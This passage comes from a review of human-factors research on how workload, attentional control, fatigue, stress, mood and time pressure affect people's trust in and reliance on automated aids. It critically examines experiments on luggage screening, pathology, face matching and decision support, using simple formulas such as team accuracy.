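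The researchers also manipulated task load, but the manipulation did not predict use of the automation. The difficulty levels were 3-9-6-9-3 in some trials and 9-3-9-6-9 in others. These sequences differ more in order than in average difficulty (6 versus 7.2), so they only weakly test whether a heavier load increases reliance.

Each additional ten percentage points of time with the automation on was associated with about one more point on the task score, but there was almost no relation with reported workload. Ranes and colleagues think the aviators kept supervising the automation, so they exchanged one kind of work for another.

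The automation may have reduced aviators' workload in a way the analysis could not detect. If they switched it on when they were busiest, their workload could have fallen and still been at least as high, on average, as when they worked by hand. To test this, an experimenter would need to decide at random when the automation was on.

### The routes behind the results

The table shows what happened to trust, behaviour and looking in each case and which route fits best. In the rows for the penalty and tracking-target experiments, "trust" means the score on the performance questions.

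| Condition | Trust | Reliance | Looking at the aided task | Best-fitting route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavier tracking load (Karpinsky and colleagues) | Fell | Little freedom to vary it | Fell | Exposure |
| Heavier tracking load with a penalty | Rose slightly | Little freedom to vary it | No clear change | Trust, on weak evidence |
| Heavier tracking load, relaxed target | Fell | Little freedom to vary it | Fell across both target groups | Exposure |
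| Heavier tracking load, strict target | No change | Little freedom to vary it | Fell across both target groups | None; counts against exposure |
| More radio messages | No change | Little freedom to vary it | Gaze more spread out | None |
| More aircraft, after news of an attack (Daly) | No clear change | Rose | Not reported | Cost |
| Heavier task load (Zhang and Yang) | No change | No change | Fell | Cost, for monitoring only |
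| Higher reported workload (Ranes and colleagues) | Did not predict use | Followed more prompts | Not reported | Cost, if workload was the cause |

The comparison between trust and self-confidence could also explain the last increase in reliance and the one in Daly's experiment. A person with too many aircraft to direct may conclude that she can no longer do it well by hand, and so accept the system's advice without trusting it any more than before. Neither Daly nor Ranes and colleagues asked people how confident they were that they could do the work themselves, so their data cannot separate loss of confidence from a wish to save effort.

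The exposure route would be easier to test with the warning light. In both the penalty and tracking-target experiments, some students did the heavier load first and others the lighter. If being busy gave them a mistaken belief about the light, those who started with the heavier load should have kept distrusting it for a while after the load fell. If they were only irritated, or were partly rating their own performance, their trust should have recovered more quickly. However, Sato and colleagues reported trust averaged across the two orders.

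## Attention, fatigue, stress and mood

A phone call adds to the demands on our waterworks operator. A sleepless night leaves those demands the same but reduces her attentional capacity, the amount of attention she has available at a given moment. If the pumps and the phone take up 60% of her capacity when she is rested, they take up 80% when tiredness has reduced it by a quarter.

Attentional control is how well a person focuses attention and switches it between tasks. A person with plenty of attention can still direct it to the wrong screen. Attentional control is largely a lasting trait, so researchers can only observe it, and people with more of it may also differ in other ways. Fatigue, stress and mood are temporary, and experimenters can induce them, which makes it easier to tell what caused a change in trust or reliance.

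### Attention withheld from checking

Complacency is monitoring an automated process too little and so missing its failures. Automation bias means accepting wrong automated advice, or missing a problem because the automation did not flag it. Researchers had mostly studied the two separately until Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) that attention is central to both. Complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. She shifts attention to the manual tasks because they will not get done otherwise, while the automation usually works without her. A person who accepts a computer's diagnosis without looking at the evidence is saving attention in the same way.

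The habit of skipping checks can reinforce itself. Suppose our operator skips her check on ten alarms in a row. If each alarm has a 90% chance of being genuine, the chance that all ten are genuine is 35% (0.9¹⁰), so she will probably stop a healthy pump. If each has a 99% chance, there is a 90% chance that nothing goes wrong, and she may well decide that checking is a waste of time. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, also expected trust and automation bias to develop through feedback from experience with an aid. They found that a failure of the aid had a stronger effect than a period when it worked well.

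*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided evidence that competing tasks affect how well people monitor automation. In four 30-minute sessions on a flight simulator, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while automation watched for system malfunctions. They were supposed to catch any malfunctions it missed. For some participants the automation detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, and for others it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant automation were much worse at noticing its failures than those with the switching automation. When monitoring was the only task, participants noticed failures very efficiently with either kind.

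The difference between constant and alternating automation is an effect of the machine, while the finding that people missed failures when they also had to steer and manage fuel is an effect of the situation. Those extra tasks increased the demand on people without changing their capacity, so the experiment is evidence about workload as much as attention. Missed failures are also a measure of behaviour rather than trust.

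Manzey and colleagues distinguish three ways a person can come to follow an automated aid's wrong advice. She may skip some of the necessary checks, see that the evidence contradicts the advice but follow the advice anyway, or look at the contradictory evidence without taking it in. Only the second clearly involves too much trust, since the other two are lapses of attention.

In earlier studies from Manzey's group, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of these errors seem to have come from incomplete checking, because few people who checked all the necessary information made them. But incomplete checking can't explain every case. Manzey and colleagues also describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots followed wrong advice about ice on their aircraft, even though the aircraft's movement, which they could notice without opening a display, contradicted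 it.

### Good and poor control of attention

If complacency depends on attention, people who manage their attention well should treat the same automation differently from people who don't. Chen and Terrence (2008), in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, tested this with 24 students who played the gunner in a simulated tank. The students looked for hostile targets, operated a ground robot and answered questions over the radio, all at once. An aid pointed to targets with a mark on the screen and a vibration on the matching side of a belt. The aid tended to give false alarms for half the students and to miss targets for the other half. Both versions were right in 12 of 20 cases.

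| Aid | Targets flagged | Targets missed | False alarms | Correctly silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prone to false alarms | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Prone to misses | 2 | 8 | 0 | 10 |

Before the task, the students filled in a questionnaire about their attentional control, or how well they concentrate and switch between activities. Those with poor attentional control found more hostile targets with the aid that gave false alarms, while those with good control found more with the aid that missed targets.

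Chen and Terrence conclude that students with poor attentional control depended on the aid. They acted on its alerts, which worked well when it flagged every target, but they also assumed there was nothing to find when it gave no alert. Students with good attentional control searched for themselves. They found more than the two targets that the miss-prone aid flagged, but they ignored many alerts from the aid that flagged every target and so missed some of those targets.

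The number of civilians that students spotted is a rough check on this explanation. The aid never flagged civilians, so students who spotted more of them had probably looked at the gunner's screen more. Students with good control spotted more civilians when their aid was prone to misses, as they would if they were searching the screen themselves. Students with poor control spotted about the same number with either aid.

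Chen and Terrence also suggest that students with poor attention control trusted the aid more. Their trust questionnaire doesn't support this, because the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly. Their second explanation, based on Lee and Moray's work, is that students with good attention control were confident that they could juggle tasks and so preferred to do the work themselves. This fits the ratings better, but Chen and Terrence did not measure self-confidence in the gunnery task. The attention questionnaire may have partly measured self-confidence unintentionally, since one of its items is about whether people find it easy to alternate between two tasks. In earlier studies by Chen's group, scores on this questionnaire were only weakly related to how well people multitasked.

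The finding comes from a small sample of about six students of each kind for each aid, if the groups were even. *Effects of imperfect automation and individual differences on concurrent performance* (Chen and Terrence, 2009) appears to be a journal report of the same experiment. *Individual Differences In Human-Robot Interaction In A Military Multitasking Environment* (2011) also reports that attentional control affected how people used unreliable automation, but it covers the same combination of jobs and may draw on the same data, so neither paper is clearly an independent replication.

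### A night without sleep

Fatigue directly changes a person's capacity, and it could plausibly make them check an automated aid either more or less. Tired people might save effort by accepting the aid's output, and in earlier experiments on fault management, operators who had lost a night's sleep collected less information. But people who know they are tired might worry about making a mistake and check more carefully.

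Manzey's group in Berlin tested these predictions with 32 engineering students, who supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When something broke, an alarm sounded and an aid diagnosed the fault. The students could check the diagnosis by clicking on gauges and graphs, which each stayed visible for ten seconds. For half the students, the aid only gave the diagnosis, while for the other half it also carried out the repair once they confirmed it. The researchers told all the students that the aid was highly reliable but imperfect, and warned them to check its diagnoses.

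Each student worked one session from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and another from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. The sessions were a week apart, and half the students did the night session first. The aid was right every time until near the end of the second session, when it gave one wrong diagnosis.

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Rated sleepiness (1–7) | 2.44 | 4.67 |
| Time from alarm to first repair order | 19.6 s | 22.7 s |
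| Share of the necessary readings checked | 92% | 97% |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

Tired students checked more. The extra three seconds could partly reflect slower thinking, but thinking slowly would not lead people to open more gauges. The increase from 92% to 97% is small, but it is the better evidence because it comes from the same people by day and by night.

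The difference in errors is more striking but less certain, since a test suited to such small numbers gives a p-value of about 0.04. The order of the sessions also makes the difference harder to interpret. Students who saw the aid's wrong diagnosis during the day had done their first session at night. They may have checked the aid carefully that night, found it right every time, and checked it less carefully a week later. Some of the difference would then come from what they had learned about the aid while tired rather than from being alert when it failed.

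The daytime errors fit the attention explanation. The seven students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at an average of only 61.5% of the readings they needed for that fault, while the nine who rejected it had looked at all of them. The seven had also checked less and less as the session went on.

The students were more careful at night, but they responded more slowly to a secondary task and rated their workload and effort higher, although the task was the same. These ratings are consistent with reduced capacity, though the additional checking was also extra work. After the aid was switched off at the end of the night session, students whose aid had carried out the repairs had more trouble going back to doing everything themselves than during the day.

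The researchers did not ask about trust, so the students may have trusted the aid less at night, or they may have trusted it as much as ever but doubted themselves. Under the comparison rule, people who doubt themselves should rely more on the machine, but someone afraid of overlooking something may also check twice. The researchers suggest that people who have lost sleep take fewer risks, and that checking may have helped the students stay awake. They add that the effect may occur only in work that leaves time for extra checks.

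The extra care lasted through the two hours the students spent with the aid that night. Two hours is too short to predict how a month of bad sleep would affect someone. The students had also just heard a warning to check, and they knew researchers were recording their actions. A nurse at the end of a fourth night shift has neither prompt, and this single experiment gives little reason to expect the same care from her.

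### Stress without a deadline

Deadlines cause stress and leave less time to check, so an experiment that uses a deadline can't separate the effect of stress from the effect of lost time. McGuire and Bernkopf (2023), in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*, avoided this problem by stressing people before the task began. They used the Trier Social Stress Test, in which people give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of evaluators. A control group did a non-stressful version. The 80 participants came from the Naval Postgraduate School in California, and 75 were on active military duty.

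The stress test worked. Anxiety scores rose by almost ten points in the stressed group and did not change reliably in the control group. In the last two saliva samples, levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, were 60% to 80% higher in the stressed group than in the control group.

The participants then tried to predict the next number in a sequence of ones, twos and threes. On each of 100 trials they gave an answer, saw an AI partner's answer and made a final choice. Two partners alternated every ten trials. One was right 90% of the time and the other 60%, but the instructions described both as about 90% reliable. McGuire and Bernkopf measured reliance as the share of disagreements in which a participant switched to the partner's answer.

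The researchers had predicted that stress would increase reliance, by pushing people towards quick intuitive decisions, and leave trust unchanged. Instead, stressed participants rated their trust in both partners higher (p = 0.009), but stress had no significant effect on reliance across the whole sample. This is one of the few experiments in which a situational condition changed trust without significantly changing reliance.

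The paper's abstract nevertheless states that stress affected reliance on the more reliable partner. That claim depends on an analysis of the men alone; the 17 women were too few to compare with them. Half the participants knew that they would earn 40 cents for each correct answer, and the others did not know they would be paid. Among the 31 men who did not know, stress reduced reliance on the more reliable partner (p = 0.034), the opposite of the prediction. Among the men who did know, stress made no difference. A p-value of 0.034 in one of several subgroups could easily be due to chance.

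The rise in trust is also uncertain. It comes from participants' ratings of each partner on a seven-point scale after all the trials. McGuire and Bernkopf did not report an effect of stress on a second measure, how much money participants chose to invest with each partner. They also did not report that stress changed how reliable participants thought the partners were, so stressed people apparently felt more trust without believing that the advice had been better. Perhaps people who have just had an unpleasant time in front of human judges welcome a partner that does not judge them, though the experiment did not test this.

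Participants rated their trust only once, so the data can't show when it rose or how long the rise lasted. The data also can't show whether other kinds of stress would raise trust. Stress from a bad speech has nothing to do with the AI partner, but an operator who is anxious because a tank is about to overflow has a reason to think about the alarm's mistakes.

Money had a clearer effect than stress. Participants who knew about the payment trusted the better partner more and rated its reliability closer to the true figure of 90%. They probably watched more closely whether its answers were right. This would be the exposure route, since attention determines how much people learn from the same record of successes and errors.

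### Mood, emotion and liking

A mood is a general feeling, such as cheerfulness, that isn't about anything in particular and may last for hours. An emotion is usually shorter and is about something specific, such as an operator's anger about an email from a supplier. Liking is an attitude towards the system itself. An operator may like an alarm for its pleasant chime and clear display without trusting it, or trust one whose noise she can't stand.

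A mood unrelated to a machine could affect people's trust in it if they mistake the mood for a reaction to the machine. According to one theory in psychology, people often judge something by asking themselves how they feel about it, so a good mood leads them to judge it more favourably. This effect should be strongest when they have little other information. But knowing whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant is not enough to predict its effect, because equally unpleasant feelings had different effects in research on other kinds of judgement.

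In *Accounting for the human in cyberspace*, Stokes, Lyons and colleagues (2010) linked positive mood to higher trust in automation early in an interaction. According to the theory, mood should matter at this stage because new users have seen little of the system's performance.

An experiment published the following year also measured liking and reliance. Participants watched video clips chosen to put them in a good or bad mood, then screened X-ray images with the help of a fictitious automated system. Happier participants trusted and liked the system more throughout the task. Early on, only liking predicted reliance. Trust predicted reliance later, while self-confidence had no significant direct effect on it at any point.

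If this is right, a feeling can affect reliance directly rather than through trust. A person may follow a new system's advice at first because she finds it agreeable, and only later because she thinks it will help her. The evidence for this order is weaker than the evidence about mood, because the experimenters manipulated people's moods but only measured their liking. A general enthusiasm for gadgets, for example, could have made people both like the system and follow it. The experiment also doesn't show how long the effect of a mood lasts after the mood has passed, since the task took place soon after the clips.

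Later results are less clear-cut. A team at Stanford tried to put people in a positive, negative or neutral mood before they used a smart speaker. According to Stanford News (2020), the researchers had expected sad people to be more suspicious of the speaker and happy people to be more trusting. Trust depended most on how well people thought the speaker performed. Mood made a difference among those who felt that the speaker had met their expectations. They trusted it more after either a positive or a negative mood induction than after a neutral one.

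This result doesn't fit a theory in which good moods raise trust and bad moods lower it. Perhaps any strong feeling makes people respond more warmly to a device that works. But the result may also be due to how the group was chosen. The researchers tried to change people's moods before asking whether the speaker had met their expectations, so mood could have influenced the answer. If sad people expected less, for instance, more of them would have been satisfied, and the satisfied people in the three mood groups would not have been comparable.

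*Emotional Tides in the Sea of Automation* (2026), a doctoral dissertation supervised by the psychologist who ran the earlier X-ray experiment, tested whether happiness, interest, anger, sadness and fear affected people's trust in an X-ray screening aid. It also tested whether these emotions affected people's reliance on the aid and how well trust and reliance held up after the aid made an error. The manipulation produced some of the emotions, but the main result was null. This is a reason for caution about the earlier finding, because the task was similar and the newer experiment looked at several emotions instead of only a good or bad mood. However, it wasn't an exact replication, and a null result can't rule out a small effect.

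A brief mood could have an effect that outlasts it if it influences whether a person tries an optional system, since someone who leaves the system off learns nothing about it. An experimenter could test this by inducing a mood before people first encounter an optional system, then measuring their mood and their liking, trust and use of the system, both at that first encounter and several days later.

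## Time pressure

A person is under time pressure when a task takes most or all of the time available for it. Suppose our waterworks operator has one pump to watch and three seconds after each alarm to decide whether to stop it. Reading the gauge takes her two seconds. She is under time pressure, but her workload is low because the reading is easy and she has nothing else to do. If she instead has fifty pumps to compare and a phone to answer, but nobody needs her conclusions until next week, her workload is high and the time pressure is low.

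A deadline usually raises workload too, partly because workload questionnaires ask people how rushed they feel. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, gave 45 people either 5 or 10 seconds to search an X-ray of a bag for a gun or knife. When using an automated aid, those with the shorter limit rated how rushed they felt 5.9 points higher on a 21-step scale, but rated mental demand only 2.6 points higher. Deadlines can also cause stress, but the experiment with speeches and mental arithmetic showed that stress can occur without one.

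Experimenters create time pressure by limiting how long people can view the material, limiting how long they have to answer, showing them a clock or lengthening a queue of tasks. These methods are not equivalent. Someone who sees a photograph for two seconds but has unlimited time to answer has enough time to think but less evidence to use, so the task is more difficult as well as more hurried.

### The argument that haste can help

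Rushing tends to make people less accurate, but some researchers have argued that it can improve results when people work with an aid that is more accurate than they are. They reason that a user who has time forms her own view and overrules the aid when they disagree. The aid is usually right in these cases, so most of her corrections are mistakes. A rushed user has no time to make them, so she and the aid together get more cases right.

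A little algebra shows what this requires. Let h be the person's accuracy alone, r the aid's accuracy and f the share of disagreements in which the person gives way. If she gives way equally often to right and wrong advice, then

team accuracy = h + f(r − h)

The team's accuracy depends on the operator's accuracy (h), the aid's accuracy (r) and the fraction of disagreements in which she gives way to the aid (f). At f = 0 she effectively works alone, and at f = 1 she copies the aid. The team's accuracy falls short of the aid's by (1 − f)(r − h). Haste lowers h, which widens the gap between operator and aid, so it improves the team's accuracy only if f rises enough to compensate. In an invented example, the operator is right 80% of the time when unhurried and 70% when hurried, and she normally gives way in 40% of disagreements.

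| Aid's accuracy | Unhurried | Hurried, gives way in 80% of disagreements | Hurried, still gives way in 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 90% | 80% |
| 65% | 74% | 66% | 68% |

Time pressure improves the result only with the better aid, and only if the operator becomes much more willing to follow it. Even then, the operator does worse than the aid would alone. To do better than the aid, the operator would have to defer to correct advice more often than to incorrect advice, and time pressure leaves little time to tell them apart.

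### Experiments on finding targets

The main evidence for the argument comes from Stephen Rice and his colleagues, who had people search for targets with an aid that indicated whether one was present. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) describes a 2009 experiment by Rice and Keller in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. People under time pressure tended to comply with it and did as well as the aid or better.

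Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, also varied the aid's reliability, in a simulated search for targets from an uncrewed aircraft. People depended more on the aid when they had less time. This improved the results when the aid was highly reliable and made them worse when its reliability was low, as the formula implies. Rice and colleagues suggest that time pressure might be used to stop people relying too little on very good systems. This would be risky outside a laboratory, because whoever set the deadline would have to know that the aid was still reliable.

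Tunstall and Rice then varied how hard the targets were to find, and time pressure helped less when they were easy to find. An unhurried person who can see the target plainly is about as accurate as the aid, so she loses little by overruling it, and rushing her would prevent few mistakes.

### Luggage, letters and faces

Later experiments mostly found no benefit from time pressure. In two luggage-screening experiments by Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey, people had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) note in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* that participants agreed with many of the aid's wrong recommendations. When the advice came before people inspected the bag, time pressure worsened decisions with or without an aid. When it came afterwards, time pressure worsened decisions only for people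 without an aid. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

In a bag-screening experiment by Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, the aid was right 85% of the time. Accuracy fell from 90.4% with ten seconds per bag to 83.7% with five, but hurried people showed no sign of depending more on the aid. People working alone were right 88.3% of the time on average, more often than the aid. With only five seconds, though, they became worse than the aid at telling dangerous bags from safe ones, so they could have gained by following it more. Rieger and colleagues suggest that earlier studies imposed much stricter time limits, which may have forced people to depend on the aid.

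In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey had people look for letters hidden in a simulated medical image, which they uncovered bit by bit with a mouse. Time pressure worsened the performance of people working alone but had no detectable effect on those with an automated aid. People searched less of the image when they were hurried and when they had the aid. Even with the aid, they did worse than the aid alone, however much time they had.

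An aid reduces the effect of haste on accuracy even when people follow it no more than before. By the formula, if h falls and f stays the same, team accuracy falls by only (1 − f) times as much. Such results therefore do not show that hurried people followed the aid more. The reduced searching is better evidence of a change in behaviour.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, for example, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of face photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether both showed the same person. After answering, participants saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system and could change their own. They knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time. The table shows their first-answer accuracy, calculated from the paper's reported averages, and the value of f that the formula then gives.

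| Viewing time | First answer right | Final answer right | Answers changed | Disagreements in which people gave way (f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% | 49% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% | 51% |
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% | 50% |

People changed more answers when they saw the faces for less time. Hua and colleagues interpret this as greater reliance, but acknowledge that worse first answers leave more room for change. Judging by the last column, this seems to account for nearly all of the increase. At every viewing time, people adopted the system's answer in about half of their disagreements with it, but they disagreed more often when they had seen the faces for less time. The calculation is rough because it assumes that people accepted right and wrong advice equally often, but it gives little sign that they became more willing to defer.

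Hua and colleagues also predicted that hurried people would accept more of the system's errors. When the system was wrong, accuracy fell by 44% from first to final answer among people who had two seconds and by 31% among those who had ten. The difference was not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors in each condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

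Time pressure made people worse at judging advice in an experiment that Tatasciore and Loft describe in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*. Participants had 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject an aid's choice of uncrewed vehicle for a mission. With less time, they used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. According to Salatino and colleagues, participants with less time also caught fewer of the aid's errors. More information about the aid's reasoning helped overall, but it did not remove the harm from time pressure, perhaps because reading it also takes time.

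### The cheapest answer when time is short

Participants in these experiments received advice at different points, which may partly explain why the results disagree. Accepting advice is the quickest option when it comes first, but people who have already answered can save time by keeping their answer. If time pressure leads people to choose the quickest option, it should increase reliance when advice comes first and could reduce it when advice comes after they have answered.

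*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) compared the two arrangements. Participants chose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by applying logical rules to their symptoms. The AI recommended a medicine and gave a short explanation. Its recommendation was the best medicine 60% of the time, a valid but second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with no clock or with a clock and a recommended time of 60 seconds per alien. Nothing happened if they took longer. The scores below give half credit for a second-best medicine.

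| Help from the AI | Score, no clock | Score, clock | Seconds per alien, no clock | Seconds per alien, clock | Agreement with poor advice, no clock | Agreement with poor advice, clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice first | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

When people saw the advice before answering, time pressure clearly increased their agreement with wrong or second-best recommendations. When they had to answer for themselves first, the increase was smaller and uncertain. Some of the extra agreement may be coincidence, since a hurried person working alone could also settle for a second-best medicine. Still, the difference between the two conditions fits the idea that people under pressure choose the option that takes the least effort.

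Swaroop and colleagues also describe a study by Cao and colleagues in which people always answered before seeing the advice. Cutting the time for the first answer did not consistently increase reliance on the advice, while cutting the time to reconsider after seeing it usually reduced reliance. A deadline can thus reduce reliance on a machine if it limits the time people have to change their minds.

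People who accepted more poor advice may still have been working well. At the average speeds in the table, someone under time pressure who saw the AI's advice first would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes and earn about 22 points, compared with 16 aliens and 12 points without time pressure. Someone under time pressure who answered before seeing the advice would earn about 17 points. But the faster worker would also make more mistakes in total, which would matter with real patients. In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop and colleagues found that for people who tended to copy the AI, answering first raised scores on hard puzzles under time pressure from 55% to 70%, which seemed worth the extra time.

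Time pressure can also make people worse at using advice, whether it is right or wrong. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, a 2024 paper, reports that hurried people relied more on AI advice overall. But they were less likely to correct a wrong first answer when the advice was right, and less likely to keep a right first answer when the advice was wrong. Greater deference would explain only the second change. In the same study, the threat of losing money had a different effect from a deadline, and people facing that threat spent 40% longer on their first decision.

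### Pathologists against the clock

Most of these participants were students or members of the public, but in *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 people who work with tissue samples, including 25 pathologists. More than half of the 28 had over 15 years' experience. Participants estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells, which matters because some genetic tests work only if a sample contains enough tumour DNA. Each person judged 20 images alone, then the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. They had a ten-second countdown for half of the images in each round. The AI was a working system that was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

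Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance with a version of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI's estimate is 40%, and her final estimate is 32%. She has moved 12 points from her first estimate and is still 8 points from the advice, so her score is 12 / (8 + 12) = 0.6. The ordinary weight of advice is also 0.6, because she has covered 12 of the 20 points between her first estimate and the AI's.

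The two measures differ when she moves outside that range. If her final estimate is 10%, she has moved away from the advice and her ordinary weight is −0.5. The new formula gives 10 / (30 + 10) = 0.25, which looks like mild reliance. The new formula avoids negative scores but loses the direction in which she moved.

Average reliance rose from 0.48 without a countdown to 0.54 with one (p = 0.017). In a regression predicting the final estimate, the weight on the AI's figure rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under time pressure, while the weight on the pathologist's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that people rely more on the AI to reduce the mental strain of working quickly.

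Another explanation is that hurried estimates are more erratic. Even a pathologist who ignores the AI will rarely give the same estimate two weeks later. If she moves from 20% to 25% by chance and the AI's estimate is 40%, her reliance score is 0.25. More erratic estimates would raise the average score even if nobody paid more attention to the AI. They would also weaken the link between first and final estimates in the regression, and the AI's estimate could gain weight because it tends to follow the true percentage. The average error without the AI rose from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points under the countdown, which is some sign that estimates became more erratic. A group that repeated the task without the AI would have shown how much of the movement was chance.

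Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgement. They treated an estimate of the share of tumour cells as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure, because one common genetic test requires at least that share. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI (about 7%), a person who had been correct alone ended up wrong along with the AI. Half of these cases occurred with the countdown and half without, so time pressure did not make them more frequent.

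The errors in these cases were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues take this to mean that time pressure made the bias more severe. But there were only 19 cases in each condition, and the errors varied widely. A standard test on the reported averages gives a p-value of about 0.19, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Across all images, the AI reduced people's errors, and the average error with its help was almost the same with the countdown (12.2 points) as without it (11.7).

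Participants' reliance on the AI fell by about 0.06 for each step up a four-step scale of experience, and by 0.03 for each extra point of confidence in their first estimates on a five-point scale. The confidence result fits the comparison route, though it was barely statistically significant. Participants who were more confident in their final estimates had relied more on the AI, perhaps because agreeing with it reassured them. The analysis did not test whether time pressure changed any of these relationships.

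### Queues of customers

Time pressure at work comes more often from a queue than from a countdown. Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026), in *Algorithm Reliance*, studied this with simulated customers who wanted a joke. Participants saw how each customer had rated four jokes and recommended one of eight others. They could select an algorithm's choice with one click. In the busier setting, a new customer arrived every eight seconds on average. Participants earned more for recommending jokes that customers liked and for serving customers quickly, with time in the queue included.

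Participants were more willing to take the algorithm's advice when customers arrived faster and when the algorithm was better. But they served customers faster than people without an algorithm only if they had both a long queue and the better algorithm, although working faster would have earned everyone more. Many apparently still spent time thinking about whether to take the advice before taking it. Those with the long queue and the better algorithm increasingly accepted its choice by default and became especially quick in the later rounds.

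People with a longer queue also serve more customers, which gives them more experience with the algorithm. An earlier version of the study, *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure* (2022), reports that the queue's effect on reliance grew over time and attributes this to the added experience and feedback. If so, part of the effect comes from experience rather than haste. Comparing people after they had served the same number of customers would help to separate the two.

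### Attitudes under a deadline

The joke experiment shows how easily behaviour can be taken as evidence about trust. In *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*, a University of Michigan article about the study, Snyder argues that workers must trust an algorithm before they will take its advice quickly. That may be true, but the questionnaire after the experiment had no trust scale. Snyder and colleagues asked participants an open question about their feelings towards the algorithm, and some general questions about uses of algorithms such as filtering spam and screening job applicants. The main results concern what people chose and how quickly.

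The luggage experiment by Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey is one of the few with trust ratings for people with more and less time. After working with the aid, participants rated it on four scales, each from 1 to 4.

| Aspect of trust | 10 seconds per bag | 5 seconds per bag |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived reliability | 2.73 | 2.43 |
| Usefulness | 3.15 | 2.68 |
| Intention | 3.50 | 3.19 |
| Transparency | 2.62 | 2.63 |

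Hurried people gave lower ratings on three of the four scales, although the aid was equally accurate for both groups. Rieger and colleagues did not report significance tests for these ratings, but the published averages and spreads give p-values of about 0.02 for usefulness, 0.05 for intention and 0.09 for perceived reliability. This is modest evidence, given that there were four scales. Hurried participants were also more frustrated and thought they had performed worse, so they may have blamed the aid for some of their own difficulties. The ratings do not support the idea that time pressure makes people trust automation more.

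Tatasciore and Loft also measured trust. Trust rose when the aid gave more information about its reasoning, but the only effects of time pressure they list are less accurate use of advice and higher workload. If time pressure didn't change trust, people used the aid's advice less accurately even though they trusted it as much as before.

Confidence may not change much under a deadline either. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which appears to analyse the same 560 pathology estimates as Rosbach and colleagues, reports average confidence in the AI-aided estimates of 3.65 out of 5 without the countdown and 3.63 with it. However, the AI's help might have reassured pathologists who would have felt much less sure working alone in ten seconds. That would hide the loss of self-confidence that the comparison route predicts.

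A deadline may instead change how responsible people feel for a decision. Salatino and colleagues had 36 Belgian military cadets and officers decide whether to launch simulated drone attacks, with 4 or 15 seconds for each decision. Participants rated their responsibility slightly lower when they had less time, at 70.8 compared with 73.3 on a scale from −100 to 100. Advice from an AI also lowered the ratings, from 75.2 to 69.1. Salatino and colleagues expected time pressure to increase reliance on the AI, but they analysed how often participants attacked, not how often they followed its advice. Feeling less responsible is consistent with deferring to the AI, but participants also felt less responsible when they simply had less time.

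The best hint that time pressure can have a lasting effect on people's opinion of an aid comes from *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010). In this study, 72 students searched for targets over two sessions with an aid that was right 95% of the time. Those who had worked under time pressure in the first session continued to comply with the aid in the second, even when they had enough time to overrule it. They may have learned during the first session that its advice was good, in which case the deadline raised their trust through exposure to the aid.

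The students may also have kept working in a way that had become a habit. In a first experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a clock. After one block with the clock, they continued to work quickly when it disappeared, although the AI in that experiment gave the best recommendation only 60% of the time. Trust ratings taken between the students' two sessions could have helped distinguish these explanations, because people can comply out of habit without trusting the aid more.

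## Organizational setting: accountability, norms and freedom to decline

Employers set most deadlines at work, and they influence how people use automation in other ways too. Suppose a new manager requires our waterworks operator to write an explanation every time she overrules the fault alarm. The alarm is as accurate as before, and her opinion of it hasn't changed. But overruling it now means half an hour of paperwork, so she may act on it more often.

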